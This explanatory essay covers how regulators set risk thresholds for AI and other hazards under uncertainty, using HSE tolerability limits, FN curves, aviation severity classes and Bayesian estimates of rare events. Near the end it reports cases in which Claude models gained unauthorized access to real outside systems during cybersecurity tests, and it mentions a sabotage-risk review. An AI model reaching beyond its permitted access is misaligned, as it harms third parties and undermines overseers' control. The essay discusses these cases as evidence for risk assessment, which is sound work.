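# Setting regulatory thresholds for catastrophic and smaller risks under uncertainty

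## What a regulatory threshold does and what is needed to set one

A regulatory threshold is a value at which the law begins to treat an activity differently. A firm above the threshold must take a further step, such as testing a product, notifying an agency, changing a design or stopping the activity. Nearly every field of regulation uses thresholds. Setting one is fairly routine when the harm is common and the records are good, but much harder when the same agency must also guard against an event that has never happened.

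Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) are in that position. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for governments, describes some risks of general-purpose AI, such as fraud and scams, as already causing documented harm, and others as uncertain but possibly severe. It calls this an "evidence dilemma". An agency that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious damage.

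The dilemma differs for small harms and catastrophes. A *small harm* is one whose individual events are limited, recoverable and frequent enough to be counted. A *catastrophe* is a rare event with very large, usually irreversible losses. Suppose an agency intervenes against a product once it has caused ten incidents. That rule is reasonable for small harms, since ten incidents do little damage and reveal how the product fails, but absurd for catastrophes, because the agency's purpose is to prevent the first one. Suppose instead that the agency requires proof of safety before any product goes on sale. That may be right for a product that could cause a catastrophe, but it places a greater burden on minor products than a few repairable failures would justify.

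### Three things called a threshold

"Threshold" has three meanings, and people using different ones can argue for a long time without disagreeing about any fact.

Setting a threshold requires a *tolerable level of risk*, which is how often harm of a given size may occur before society should refuse to put up with it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from US aviation, where failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. "Tolerable" is weaker than "acceptable". The distinction comes from *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), in which Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explains how it decides to regulate risks from work. Society tolerates a risk when it is willing to live with it for some benefit and is confident that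 the risk is worth taking and properly controlled. Individuals may still object to bearing it. Under this framework, some risks are intolerable whatever the benefits. HSE was republishing the framework in 2025 and did not intend to change its principles.

A *cut-off probability* is the probability of harm above which intervening is better than not intervening. Suppose a doctor sees a patient with a sore throat who may have a streptococcal infection. Under the "threshold model" that *How do physicians decide to treat* sets out, the doctor is indifferent between treating and not treating at some probability of infection, and she prescribes the antibiotic only if the probability is higher than that. The cut-off depends on the drawbacks of the drug as much as on the dangers of the disease.

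The *trigger* is the measurable fact that brings a legal duty into force. It might be a test result, a number of users or the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act uses the last of these. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes such thresholds as a standard way to decide whom a regulation covers, but also as imperfect proxies, because they rely on what an agency can measure even where it cannot fully measure the risk.

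An agency may do well to require a cheap remedy even for a risk that society tolerates, because the cut-off for intervening falls with the cost of intervening while the tolerable level stays the same. A trigger may also catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. In AI, the tolerable level often goes unstated. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that the field mostly judges whether a risk is acceptable by what a model can do, which captures the possibility of harm but often misses the conditions that make harm more or less likely. Koessler and colleagues propose stating the tolerable risk first, using it to help choose the capabilities that trigger extra safeguards, and then relying mainly on those capabilities when making decisions, because estimates of the risk itself are still too unreliable.

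### Expected loss, and an invented regulator

An agency needs a common measure to compare a frequent small harm with a rare catastrophe. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as a "set of triplets", each consisting of something that could happen, its likelihood and its consequences. Multiplying the likelihood by the consequences in each triplet and adding up the results gives the *expected loss*, which is the average loss per year over a very long run of years under the same conditions.

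Take an invented regulator that oversees AI systems in one country. Its figures are round numbers for easy arithmetic, and they estimate no real risk. Small harms cost 1 million dollars each, and 200 of them occurred in the past four years, or 50 a year. The expected loss is therefore 50 million dollars a year. A catastrophe would cost 1 trillion dollars. None has occurred, so there is no frequency to read off the record, but the regulator can ask what yearly chance would make the two problems equally large:

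50 million ÷ 1 trillion = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

| The invented regulator | Small harms | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per event | 1 million dollars | 1 trillion dollars |
| Events in four years | 200 | 0 |
| Frequency per year | 50 (observed) | 1 in 20,000 (assumed) |
| Expected loss per year | 50 million dollars | 50 million dollars |

The assumed frequency is only a point of comparison. If the true yearly chance were 1 in 1,000, the expected loss from catastrophe would be 1 billion dollars a year, twenty times the expected loss from small harms. At 1 in a million, it would be 1 million dollars a year, equal to the loss from a single small harm. Four years without a catastrophe are consistent with all of these frequencies, since even at 1 in 1,000 the chance of going four years without one is 99.6 percent.

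### Why equal expected losses can need different rules

If the assumed figure is right and the two expected losses are equal, the two harms may deserve the same effort from the regulator, but there are good reasons to use a different kind of rule for each.

One is irreversibility. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that when a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood, they should buy an "option" by paying something now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. Requiring a developer to be able to withdraw a system after release would be such an option. In *Irreversibility* (2010), Sunstein pointed out that any loss is irreversible in the sense that time does not run backward. He separated the value of staying flexible from the idea that some losses are unique in kind and nothing could make up for them.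 These support different policies, because flexibility is worthwhile only if the agency expects to learn something it could act on, while the loss of something irreplaceable is a reason for caution even if nobody will ever learn more.

Another reason is that the prospect of damages deters catastrophe less than it deters small harms, because a firm can pay for a $1 million harm but no firm could pay for a $1 trillion one.

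The third reason concerns learning, and it may matter most in an agency's day-to-day work. An agency can soon tell whether a rule against small harms works. If the invented regulator's rule halves their number from about 50 a year to about 25, the staff will notice within a year or so. If a rule halves the chance of catastrophe from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 40,000, nobody will see any difference in a lifetime. Engineers face the same problem in reliability testing, where the precision of an estimated failure rate depends on the number of failures and hardly at all on the number of units tested. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the statistics handbook published by NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example that a test in which 5 of 10 units fail yields more information than a test of 1,000 units with 2 failures.

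These calculations require a probability, and some critics say that no usable one exists for AI catastrophes. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replied to the computer scientists behind *AI Snake Oil*, who had argued that such risks are too uncertain to justify restrictions. He pointed out that regulators have long acted on climate change and pandemics without exact figures. He proposed that where a technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, they can follow a "maximin" strategy, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He is right about past practice, but maximin still requires an agency to judge whether a catastrophe is probable enough to count as "nontrivial", which is a vaguer kind of cut-off. Without that condition, maximin would justify almost any expense against any disaster that someone could imagine.

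### The two errors

Under any threshold, an agency may intervene against a risk that was in fact acceptable (a *false alarm*) or fail to intervene against one that was not (a *missed alarm*). With the same evidence, a stricter threshold leads to fewer missed alarms but more false ones. The agency can reduce both only with better evidence.

The relative harm of the two errors determines where the cut-off should be. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* gives a formula from clinical statistics in which the cut-off equals the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of both errors. If the two are equally bad, the cut-off is 50 percent. If a missed alarm is nine times as bad, it is 10 percent. By the same arithmetic, if a missed alarm is 999 times as bad, it is 0.1 percent. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue, without using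 the formula, that the margin of safety should be wider the more consequential and irreversible the harm.

In 2013 the European Environment Agency published a review of 88 alleged false alarms. Only four involved regulation that proved unnecessary: the US response to swine flu, and measures on saccharin, food irradiation and Southern corn leaf blight. Most of the rest were real risks, unsettled questions, alarms that never led to regulation, or cases of trading one risk against another. This gives some reason to doubt that precaution usually proves needless, but it doesn't give an error rate, because the review covered alleged false alarms rather than a sample of all precautionary rules. Errors would be even harder to count for catastrophes. If a regulator restricts a system and no catastrophe follows, the record won't show whether the restriction prevented one or there was never any danger.

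### Bayes' rule, hazard rates and simulation

Three pieces of mathematics recur in the setting of thresholds.

*Bayes' rule* determines how much new evidence should change an estimate. The agency starts with a *prior*, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing the evidence. It multiplies each prior probability by the chance of that evidence if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to one to get the updated probabilities, called the *posterior*.

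Suppose the hypothetical regulator thinks the yearly chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 20,000. Four years without a catastrophe have a 96 percent chance of happening if the true figure is 1 in 100, and a 99.98 percent chance if it is 1 in 20,000, so observing them lowers the probability of the more dangerous hypothesis only from 50 percent to 49 percent. The regulator's estimate still depends almost entirely on the prior, and the expected loss is still almost 5 billion dollars a year. For small harms, the data soon outweigh any sensible prior, since 200 independent events are enough to estimate the yearly rate to within about 7 percent. Because a few quiet years reveal so little about rare disasters, analysts rely heavily on indirect evidence from related systems and closely related events, a point recorded in the summary of UCLA's *The Starr/Garrick Special Symposium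 on Quantitative Risk Assessment*.

The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading, which applies to one instant and may change the next. Strictly, the term applies to things that can fail only once, so it suits an irreversible catastrophe. Small harms recur, so the natural measure for them is the number per year.

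Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability that the event happens at some point in the period is

P = 1 − e^(−H).

The formula comes from multiplying the chances of surviving each successive instant. When H is small, P is almost equal to H. As H grows, P falls further below it, and a cumulative hazard of 1 means a probability of 63 percent. With a constant hazard rate of 1 in 20,000 a year, ten years give H = 0.0005 and a probability of 0.05 percent. If the rate starts at 1 in 20,000 and doubles every year, ten years give H = 0.051 and a probability of 5 percent, a hundred times as much. A regulator that knows today's hazard rate but not its trend therefore knows little about the probability over the next ten years.

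*Monte Carlo simulation* helps when several inputs are uncertain at once. A computer randomly draws a value for each input from its range of plausible values, calculates the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The results show the whole spread of possible losses as well as the average. But capturing rare events takes a great many draws. If the invented regulator simulates 10,000 years with a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 20,000, there is a 61 percent chance that the simulation will include no catastrophe. In that case, the simulated average loss will be about 50 million dollars a year, while the true average for both harms together is 100 million.

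### The order of decisions

Standard risk management starts with planning, followed by identifying, analyzing, evaluating and reducing risks. Ziosi and colleagues place the choice of criteria in the planning stage, before anyone has assessed a risk. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have strong incentives to argue that a risk is acceptable once they know how large it is, and setting the limit beforehand makes that harder to argue.

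A regulator that handles both small harms and catastrophes therefore first sorts harms into classes of similar severity and sets how often harms in each class are allowed to occur. It then estimates how likely each harm is and how large the losses could be. Using those estimates and the consequences of the two errors, it can work out a cut-off probability. Looking for a trigger makes sense only after these steps, because a trigger stands in for a risk that the regulator must first describe. The regulator then needs to test the trigger on simulated cases before making it binding.

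The regulator next decides what form the rule should take (a prohibition, a graduated limit or no rule at all), whether to impose it now or wait for more evidence, and how strict to make it. It then sets duties, inspections and penalties, because a limit that no one enforces changes little. In practice, the regulator revisits these decisions. HSE describes its procedure as six stages, the last of which is to evaluate the results and revise the decision if necessary. That evaluation can rely on a count of incidents for small harms, but for catastrophes the regulator has to decide in advance what else would justify a revision.

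## Sorting harms by severity and stating how often each may occur

A *severity class* is a group of harms of similar size that a regulator treats under one rule. The regulator chooses a measure of size, such as deaths or money lost, and divides the scale into a few bands. The bands have to be wide because the estimates are rough. Nobody can say beforehand whether an accident would cost $30 million or $40 million, though experts may well agree that it would cost between $10 million and $1 billion. The regulator then gives each class a *tolerable frequency*, the number of events per year it will tolerate in that class.

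Most of the practical experience comes from chemical plants, nuclear power stations and aircraft, where the usual measure is deaths.

### Britain's three regions of risk

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into a planned nuclear power station at Sizewell, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), and by 2001 it had extended the approach to all hazards at work.

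The framework has three regions. HSE rules out an activity with an *unacceptable* risk, whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. A *broadly acceptable* risk is about as small as the risks people ignore in daily life, and HSE does not usually ask the operator to reduce it further. A risk between the two is *tolerable* only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

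HSE sets the upper limit of tolerable risk for an individual's chance of being killed at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. The lower limit is 1 in a million for both. The upper limits seldom constrain operators. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, roughly a twentieth of the limit. In practice, most of the pressure on operators comes from the duty to reduce risks to a level as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

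Limits on individual risk can also miss large accidents. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, calculate individual risk by multiplying an accident's yearly frequency by the number of deaths, then dividing by the number of people who share the danger. Suppose a gas leak would occur once in 2,000 years and kill 100 of the 50,000 people living around a plant, with the wind deciding which 100. Each resident's yearly risk is

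100 ÷ (2,000 × 50,000) = 1 in 1 million,

which is low enough to be broadly acceptable. Yet 100 people would die together.

HSE therefore has a separate criterion for accidents at a major industrial site. It regards the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years, and the leak would fail that test. HSE based the criterion on ministers' judgment that the risk from the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, was just tolerable after improvements. It warns that the criterion may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

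Failing the test did not force a plant to close. O'Donnell's *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment* (2009) reported that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites exceeded the criterion. Later HSE guidance called risks above the criterion "uncomfortably high" instead of intolerable. Stanley and colleagues suspect that HSE changed the wording because it had no policy of forcing sites to reduce these risks.

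### Frequency-number curves

A single point such as 50 deaths in 5,000 years does not cover accidents that kill 10 people or 1,000. For those, analysts use a *frequency-number curve*, or FN curve, which plots the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people. They list every accident they can foresee, with its frequency and number of deaths. Then, for each value of N, they add up the frequencies of all accidents that kill at least N people.

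Suppose a plant could have an accident killing 10 people once in 2,000 years, one killing 100 once in 20,000 years, and one killing 1,000 once in 50,000 years. The frequency of accidents killing 10 or more is the sum of all three, 0.00057 a year. For 100 or more it is 0.00007, and for 1,000 or more it is 0.00002. The plant meets HSE's criterion because accidents killing 50 or more have a frequency of 0.00007 a year, below the limit of 0.0002. Whether it should pass at 1,000 deaths depends on the line the regulator draws through the point set by that limit at 50 deaths.

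Both axes of an FN graph are logarithmic, so the slope of the line sets how much rarer an accident must be as it gets larger. With a slope of minus 1, an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times as rare. A line of that slope through HSE's point allows 1,000 deaths once in 100,000 years, and the plant exceeds that limit by a factor of two. According to Stanley and colleagues, HSE used a slope of minus 1 in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which it has since withdrawn.

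The Dutch nuclear regulator uses a slope of minus 2. According to Koessler and colleagues, it allows an accident that kills 10 people to occur once in 100,000 years, and divides the allowed frequency by 100 for each tenfold increase in deaths. Both slopes in the table start from the Dutch limit for 10 deaths.

| Deaths, at least | Slope minus 1: yearly limit | Limit × deaths | Slope minus 2: yearly limit | Limit × deaths |
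|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 0.0001 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |

A slope of minus 1 gives every expected death the same weight, however many people die in the accident. Under the Dutch slope, an expected death in an accident that kills 1,000 counts 100 times as much as one in an accident that kills 10.

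### Should large accidents carry extra weight?

The case for giving large accidents extra weight is that a single accident that kills 1,000 people can overwhelm hospitals, empty a town and discredit an industry, while 1,000 scattered deaths do none of that.

The evidence that the public wants large accidents given extra weight is weak. O'Donnell, who worked at HSE, described a literature review that found little sign that people object to the number of deaths as such. They react more to accidents of a kind they dread, accidents that suggest further danger ahead, and accidents that seem to be the fault of a government or company. Consistent with this, after four young people died canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, the British government introduced licensing for adventure activities, although HSE noted that the historic risk of death was low. A later report for HSE found some support for giving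 large accidents extra weight in the final decision, but the balance of opinion was against including that weight in the numerical estimate of risk.

Giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people also makes the score depend on how a developer divides a project into applications. Suppose an accident with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 would kill all 100 residents of a planned housing estate, and the regulator scores risks by multiplying the frequency by the square of the deaths. The estate scores 1. If the developer instead submits ten applications for 10 residents each, they score 0.01 each and 0.1 in total, although the same accident would kill the same people. O'Donnell calls this tactic "salami slicing".

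It seems better to count effects such as a ruined town or overwhelmed hospitals in the estimate of losses, where others can check the figures, and to use a slope of minus 1, so that a harm ten times as large may occur a tenth as often. Any extra weight on large harms is a moral preference, and the regulator can defend it openly as one.

The choice of slope matters far more for AI than for chemical plants, because AI harms cover a much wider range. Suppose the hypothetical regulator tolerates 10 small harms a year and uses each slope to calculate how many larger losses to tolerate.

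| Severity class (invented) | Loss per event | Slope minus 1 | Slope minus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small harm | 1 million dollars | 10 a year | 10 a year |
| Serious harm | 1 billion dollars | once in 100 years | once in 100,000 years |
| Catastrophe | 1 trillion dollars | once in 100,000 years | once in 100 billion years |

With a slope of minus 1, the regulator's 50 small harms a year and its assumed catastrophe frequency of 1 in 20,000 are both five times the limit. With a slope of minus 2, the limit would allow only one catastrophe in about seven times the age of the universe. No test could show that an AI system meets that limit, so the regulator would have to either ban every system that could conceivably cause a catastrophe or quietly ignore its own rule.

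### Aviation's severity ladder

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) avoids the problem of slopes by describing its classes in words. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for makers of large aircraft, ranks failures of aircraft systems by severity.

| Class | Effect of the failure | Highest probability per flight-hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
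| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Failures with no effect on safety may occur at any frequency. The FAA counts two deaths as "multiple", so its most severe class includes accidents from which a society readily recovers.

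The one-in-a-billion figure looks like a considered judgment about how much safety the public is owed, but its origin is humbler. In the 1960s, British officials certifying the Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight-hours. They guessed that a tenth of those accidents came from faults in aircraft systems, which gave a target of 1 in 10 million for all such faults together. Checking that total was impractical. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the target equally among them:

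1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion.

The FAA has kept its one-in-a-billion limit on the probability of a catastrophic failure because aircraft built under its full set of rules have proved acceptably safe. It also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and it does not accept a calculated probability below the limit if experience shows that the failure can happen. For AI, the single-failure rule may be the more useful model, since an inspector can check whether a system has a second safeguard without estimating such a small probability.

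### Thresholds proposed for AI

AI has no agreed scale that sorts harms by severity and states how often each may occur. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Koessler and colleagues published their proposal soon afterwards. They set out what a regulator must decide in order to choose the numbers, but left the numbers to regulators.

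A risk threshold must first specify which risk it covers, including the scenarios, the period and the kind of causation. For a danger that already exists, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase in risk caused by AI. For example, a threshold might require that the chance of criminals using a system to do a given amount of damage rise by no more than a given number of percentage points. Copying a level from another industry would give little guidance, because accepted levels vary widely. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the yearly frequency that regulators accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

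*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, gives a fuller list of thresholds. It covers eight kinds of risk, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and economic disruption. Its "intolerable" class is therefore much broader than catastrophic risk, which some AI statutes define by numbers of deaths or dollars. Most of the thresholds describe what a model can do. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it is substantially more useful to an attacker than existing sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals.

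Koessler and colleagues distrust estimates of AI risk, so they would let risk thresholds inform decisions but not settle them. Raman and colleagues instead build the uncertainty into the threshold. They set it at a "substantial" increase in risk so that developers stop before the increase becomes "severe", and they suggest that developers may compare the upper end of the plausible range with the threshold, as well as the average. Suppose the limit is a rise of 5 percentage points in a novice's chance of success, and a trial finds a rise of 4 points with a plausible range of 1 to 9. The average is below the limit but the upper end is above it, so the developer should run a larger trial.

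The two proposals differ less on benefits than they seem to. Koessler and colleagues would allow a higher risk where the benefits are greater, but they take account of benefits when setting the threshold, before anyone applies it to a particular system. Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, and leave regulators to weigh benefits against lesser risks. HSE's framework is compatible with both views. A threshold with a wide safety margin will stop some systems whose risk was tolerable, and the right width depends on what society loses when that happens. Benefits therefore affect Raman and colleagues' approach too, when someone decides what counts as "substantial".

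### When every part passes and the whole fails

Limiting the risk from each product or to each person does not limit the total harm. Suppose the invented regulator lets each AI system cause one small harm every ten years. 5,000 systems could then cause 500 harms a year, fifty times what the regulator tolerates. Similarly, HSE considers a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million broadly acceptable, but if 300 million people bear that risk, about 300 of them die each year. Small harms can also happen together. If 10,000 firms use the same model and one fault costs each of them 1 million dollars on the same day, the total loss is 10 billion dollars, and the event belongs in a higher severity class. The regulator therefore also needs a limit on the yearly total, and it has to classify a shared fault by its combined loss.

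Splitting a hazard into scenarios has a similar effect. Suppose a developer lists 20 ways in which its system could cause a catastrophe and puts each at 1 in 150,000 a year. Each meets the invented limit of 1 in 100,000, but together they total about 1 in 7,500, more than thirteen times the limit. HSE guards against this by assessing all the chemical units that one company controls on a site as a single activity. For engineers who have to judge one scenario at a time, Stanley and colleagues describe a common rule of thumb that makes the limit ten times stricter, assuming a site has about ten similar accident scenarios. The British aviation officials did the same with their 100 failures. Such a rule is too lax if the assumed number is too low. An aircraft with 1,000 possible catastrophic failures could meet the one-in-a-billion limit on every one and still exceed the original target tenfold.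 Few people would claim to know how many ways an AI system could cause a catastrophe, so a regulator should set its limit for the total and make the developer justify how it divides that total up.

Risk can also accumulate from one release to the next. Raman and colleagues warn against judging a new model only by comparison with models already on the market. If each release is allowed to be 10 percent riskier than the last, the twentieth could be 6.7 times as risky as the model before the series, even though no single increase looks alarming. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the risk without AI, prevents this buildup.

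Judging catastrophes one at a time can also lead a society to spend too much. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed that preventing all of several catastrophes may not be worth the cost, even if preventing each one is. Suppose there are three, and people would permanently give up 20 percent of their consumption to prevent any one of them. Preventing each one costs 15 percent, so each project is worth its cost when judged alone.

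In Martin and Pindyck's model, the benefits add up while the costs multiply. With a common assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value (a relative risk aversion of 2), removing one catastrophe is worth as much as raising consumption from 1 to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 1.25, and each further one adds another 0.25. Each project leaves 85 percent of consumption. The net results, where doing nothing scores 1, are:

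- one prevented: 1.25 × 0.85 = 1.063
- two prevented: 1.50 × 0.85² = 1.084
- three prevented: 1.75 × 0.85³ = 1.075

Society does best by preventing two of the three catastrophes. Preventing the third as well would improve its prospects by 16.7 percent (from 1.50 to 1.75), but giving up another 15 percent of consumption is worthwhile only for an improvement of at least 17.6 percent. How much society should do to prevent an AI catastrophe therefore depends partly on what it already spends on preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The interaction is strong here because each project takes a large share of consumption. A measure that costs a thousandth of consumption and removes a danger this large would be worthwhile whatever society did about the other two.

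## Estimating how likely a harm is when events are many, few or absent

After deciding how often each class of harm may occur, a regulator has to estimate how often it does occur. The hypothetical regulator can use the same formula for its 200 small harms and its record of no catastrophes, and can also use it to calculate how much each estimate depends on the prior.

### Updating a rate with new events

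Suppose events happen independently at a constant but unknown average rate of λ a year. The probability of exactly n events in t years then follows the Poisson distribution:

P(n) = e^(−λt) × (λt)^n ÷ n!

The regulator also needs a prior for λ. The usual choice is a *gamma distribution*, written Gamma(a, b), whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ) and whose mean is a ÷ b. Multiplying this density by the Poisson formula adds n to the power of λ and t to the number in the exponent, so the result is another gamma distribution. After n events in t years,

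Gamma(a, b) becomes Gamma(a + n, b + t), with a mean of (a + n) ÷ (b + t).

The prior therefore works like an earlier record of a events in b years, which the regulator adds to the real one.

Suppose the invented regulator had expected 10 small harms a year but gave that guess little weight, as if it came from half an event in 0.05 years. After 200 harms in four years, its estimate is 200.5 ÷ 4.05, or 49.5 a year. If it had expected 1,000 a year with equally little weight, the estimate would be 50.1. Either way, there is a 90 percent chance that the true rate is between roughly 44 and 56. The initial guess makes a large difference only if it has about as much weight as the data. A regulator that started with the equivalent of 100 events in ten years would estimate 300 ÷ 14, or 21 a year.

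For small harms, assuming a constant rate is more dangerous than the choice of prior. The 200 harms might have come as 20 in the first year, then 40, 60 and 80. The average would still be 50 a year, but the current rate would be about 80 a year and rising. A regulator of a fast-changing technology should check for a trend before relying on the average.

### When nothing has happened

With no events, the update adds four years to b and nothing to a. Suppose the regulator's prior for the catastrophe is Gamma(0.5, 500), which has a mean of 0.001, or 1 in 1,000 a year. This is a vague prior, with a 90 percent range from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 260. After four quiet years the estimate is

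0.5 ÷ 504 = 0.000992,

which is less than 1 percent lower than before.

Another common choice is the *Jeffreys prior*, which is meant to let the data determine the result as far as possible. For an event rate it is Gamma(0.5, 0), equivalent to half an event in zero years. After the same four years it gives 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.125 catastrophes a year, or one every eight years. The two estimates differ by a factor of 126, entirely because of the choice of prior.

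On their own, four quiet years rule out only high rates. If the true rate were 0.75 events a year, the chance of four quiet years would be 5 percent, so the regulator can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. Halving an estimate of 1 in 1,000 a year would take 500 quiet years, and lowering it to the hypothetical limit of 1 in 100,000 would take 49,500. A developer therefore cannot cite the record as evidence that catastrophe is rarer than 1 in 1,000 a year. The Jeffreys estimate is not evidence that catastrophe is common either, because it comes from adding half an imaginary event to the record.

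Counting system-years instead of calendar years does not change the country's estimated yearly rate of catastrophes. If 1,000 AI systems ran for four years without a catastrophe, the regulator has 4,000 system-years of experience, and the Jeffreys prior gives a rate of 0.000125 catastrophes per system per year. Multiplying by the country's 1,000 systems gives 0.125 per year, the same estimate as counting four calendar years.

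A short period without incidents is better evidence about dangers that would appear quickly than about rare ones. METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) was more confident that the risk was low because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. If the model caused such incidents once a month on average, there would be only a 25 percent chance of six weeks without one. The same six weeks would provide almost no evidence about incidents that happen once in 1,000 years or less often.

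### Priors with a chosen average

The prior with a mean of 1 in 1,000 is a *constrained noninformative prior*, a type that Corwin Atwood devised for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Constrained Noninformative Priors* (Atwood, 1994) explained that analysts facing hostile scrutiny like priors that contain no opinion, but that these can have absurd means. For example, the Jeffreys prior for the probability that a machine fails when needed has a mean of one half. Nobody believes that a nuclear plant's emergency pump fails half the time, but with few data the estimate stays close to one half.

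Atwood's remedy lets the analyst choose the prior's mean and keeps the prior otherwise as vague as possible. It first rescales the rate so that estimates of it would be about equally precise whatever its true value. For a Poisson rate, this means taking the square root. The Jeffreys prior is flat on that scale, and Atwood's constrained prior is as close to flat as the chosen mean allows. The result is Gamma(0.5, 1 ÷ (2 × mean)), so a mean of 0.001 gives Gamma(0.5, 500).

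This prior responds too slowly when the chosen mean is badly wrong. *Minimally Informative Prior Distributions for PSA* (Kelly, Youngblood and Vedros, 2010), a paper on probabilistic safety assessment, gives the example of a pump that engineers expect to fail once in 1,000 starts. If it failed in 25 of 50 starts, the updated estimate would still be only about 5 percent, compared with about 50 percent under the Jeffreys prior. The cause is the prior's light tail, which gives a probability of only about 1 in 1,000 to failure rates above 1 percent.

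The invented regulator would have the same trouble. Suppose it used a Gamma(0.5, 500) prior for serious harms, which cost 1 billion dollars each, and three occurred within four years. Its new estimate would be 3.5 ÷ 504 a year, or one every 144 years.

Kelly and colleagues examine one remedy, a mixture of two priors, one for normal conditions and one for a degraded state. Suppose the regulator keeps Gamma(0.5, 500) but allows a 1 in 10,000 chance that this prior is wrong and serious harms happen about once a year, described by Gamma(0.5, 0.5). After four years without a serious harm, the estimate stays at about 1 in 1,000 a year. If three serious harms occur in those four years, the probability of the second prior rises to 98 percent and the estimate rises to 0.76 a year. Kelly and colleagues regard the number of parameters as a practical drawback of mixtures, and this one has five that someone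 must choose. That drawback seems minor for a regulator that might otherwise explain away a run of disasters.

### Near misses

Regulators can learn more from near misses, which are events that could have led to a catastrophe but didn't. The yearly rate of catastrophe through a given route is the yearly rate of near misses times the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe. Suppose a regulator records 12 near misses in four years. With the Jeffreys prior, it estimates a rate of 12.5 ÷ 4, or about 3.1 a year. If it judges that 1 in 3,000 near misses would become a catastrophe, the catastrophe rate through that route is about 1 in 1,000 a year.

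The second factor still comes from judgment, although the first comes from data. If the second could be anywhere between 1 in 300 and 1 in 30,000, the answer ranges from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. But engineers can break the second factor into parts they can test. For example, if three independent safeguards each fail once in 15 times, all three fail together once in 3,375. The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption of independence, since one mistake may disable several safeguards at once.

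Near misses are also hard to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each case, the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. It missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth case only while assembling material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

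Dividing three cases by the first number gives 1 in 47,000, and dividing four by the second gives 1 in 120 million. A regulator instead needs the number of cases divided by the number of tests in which the model could have reached a real system. The same outside partner had built all four tests, so a regulator estimating how often such errors arise might reasonably count one event instead of four. Near misses are still among the best evidence, provided the regulator sets the rules for counting them and knows how hard the developer looked for them.

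### Testing what a system can do

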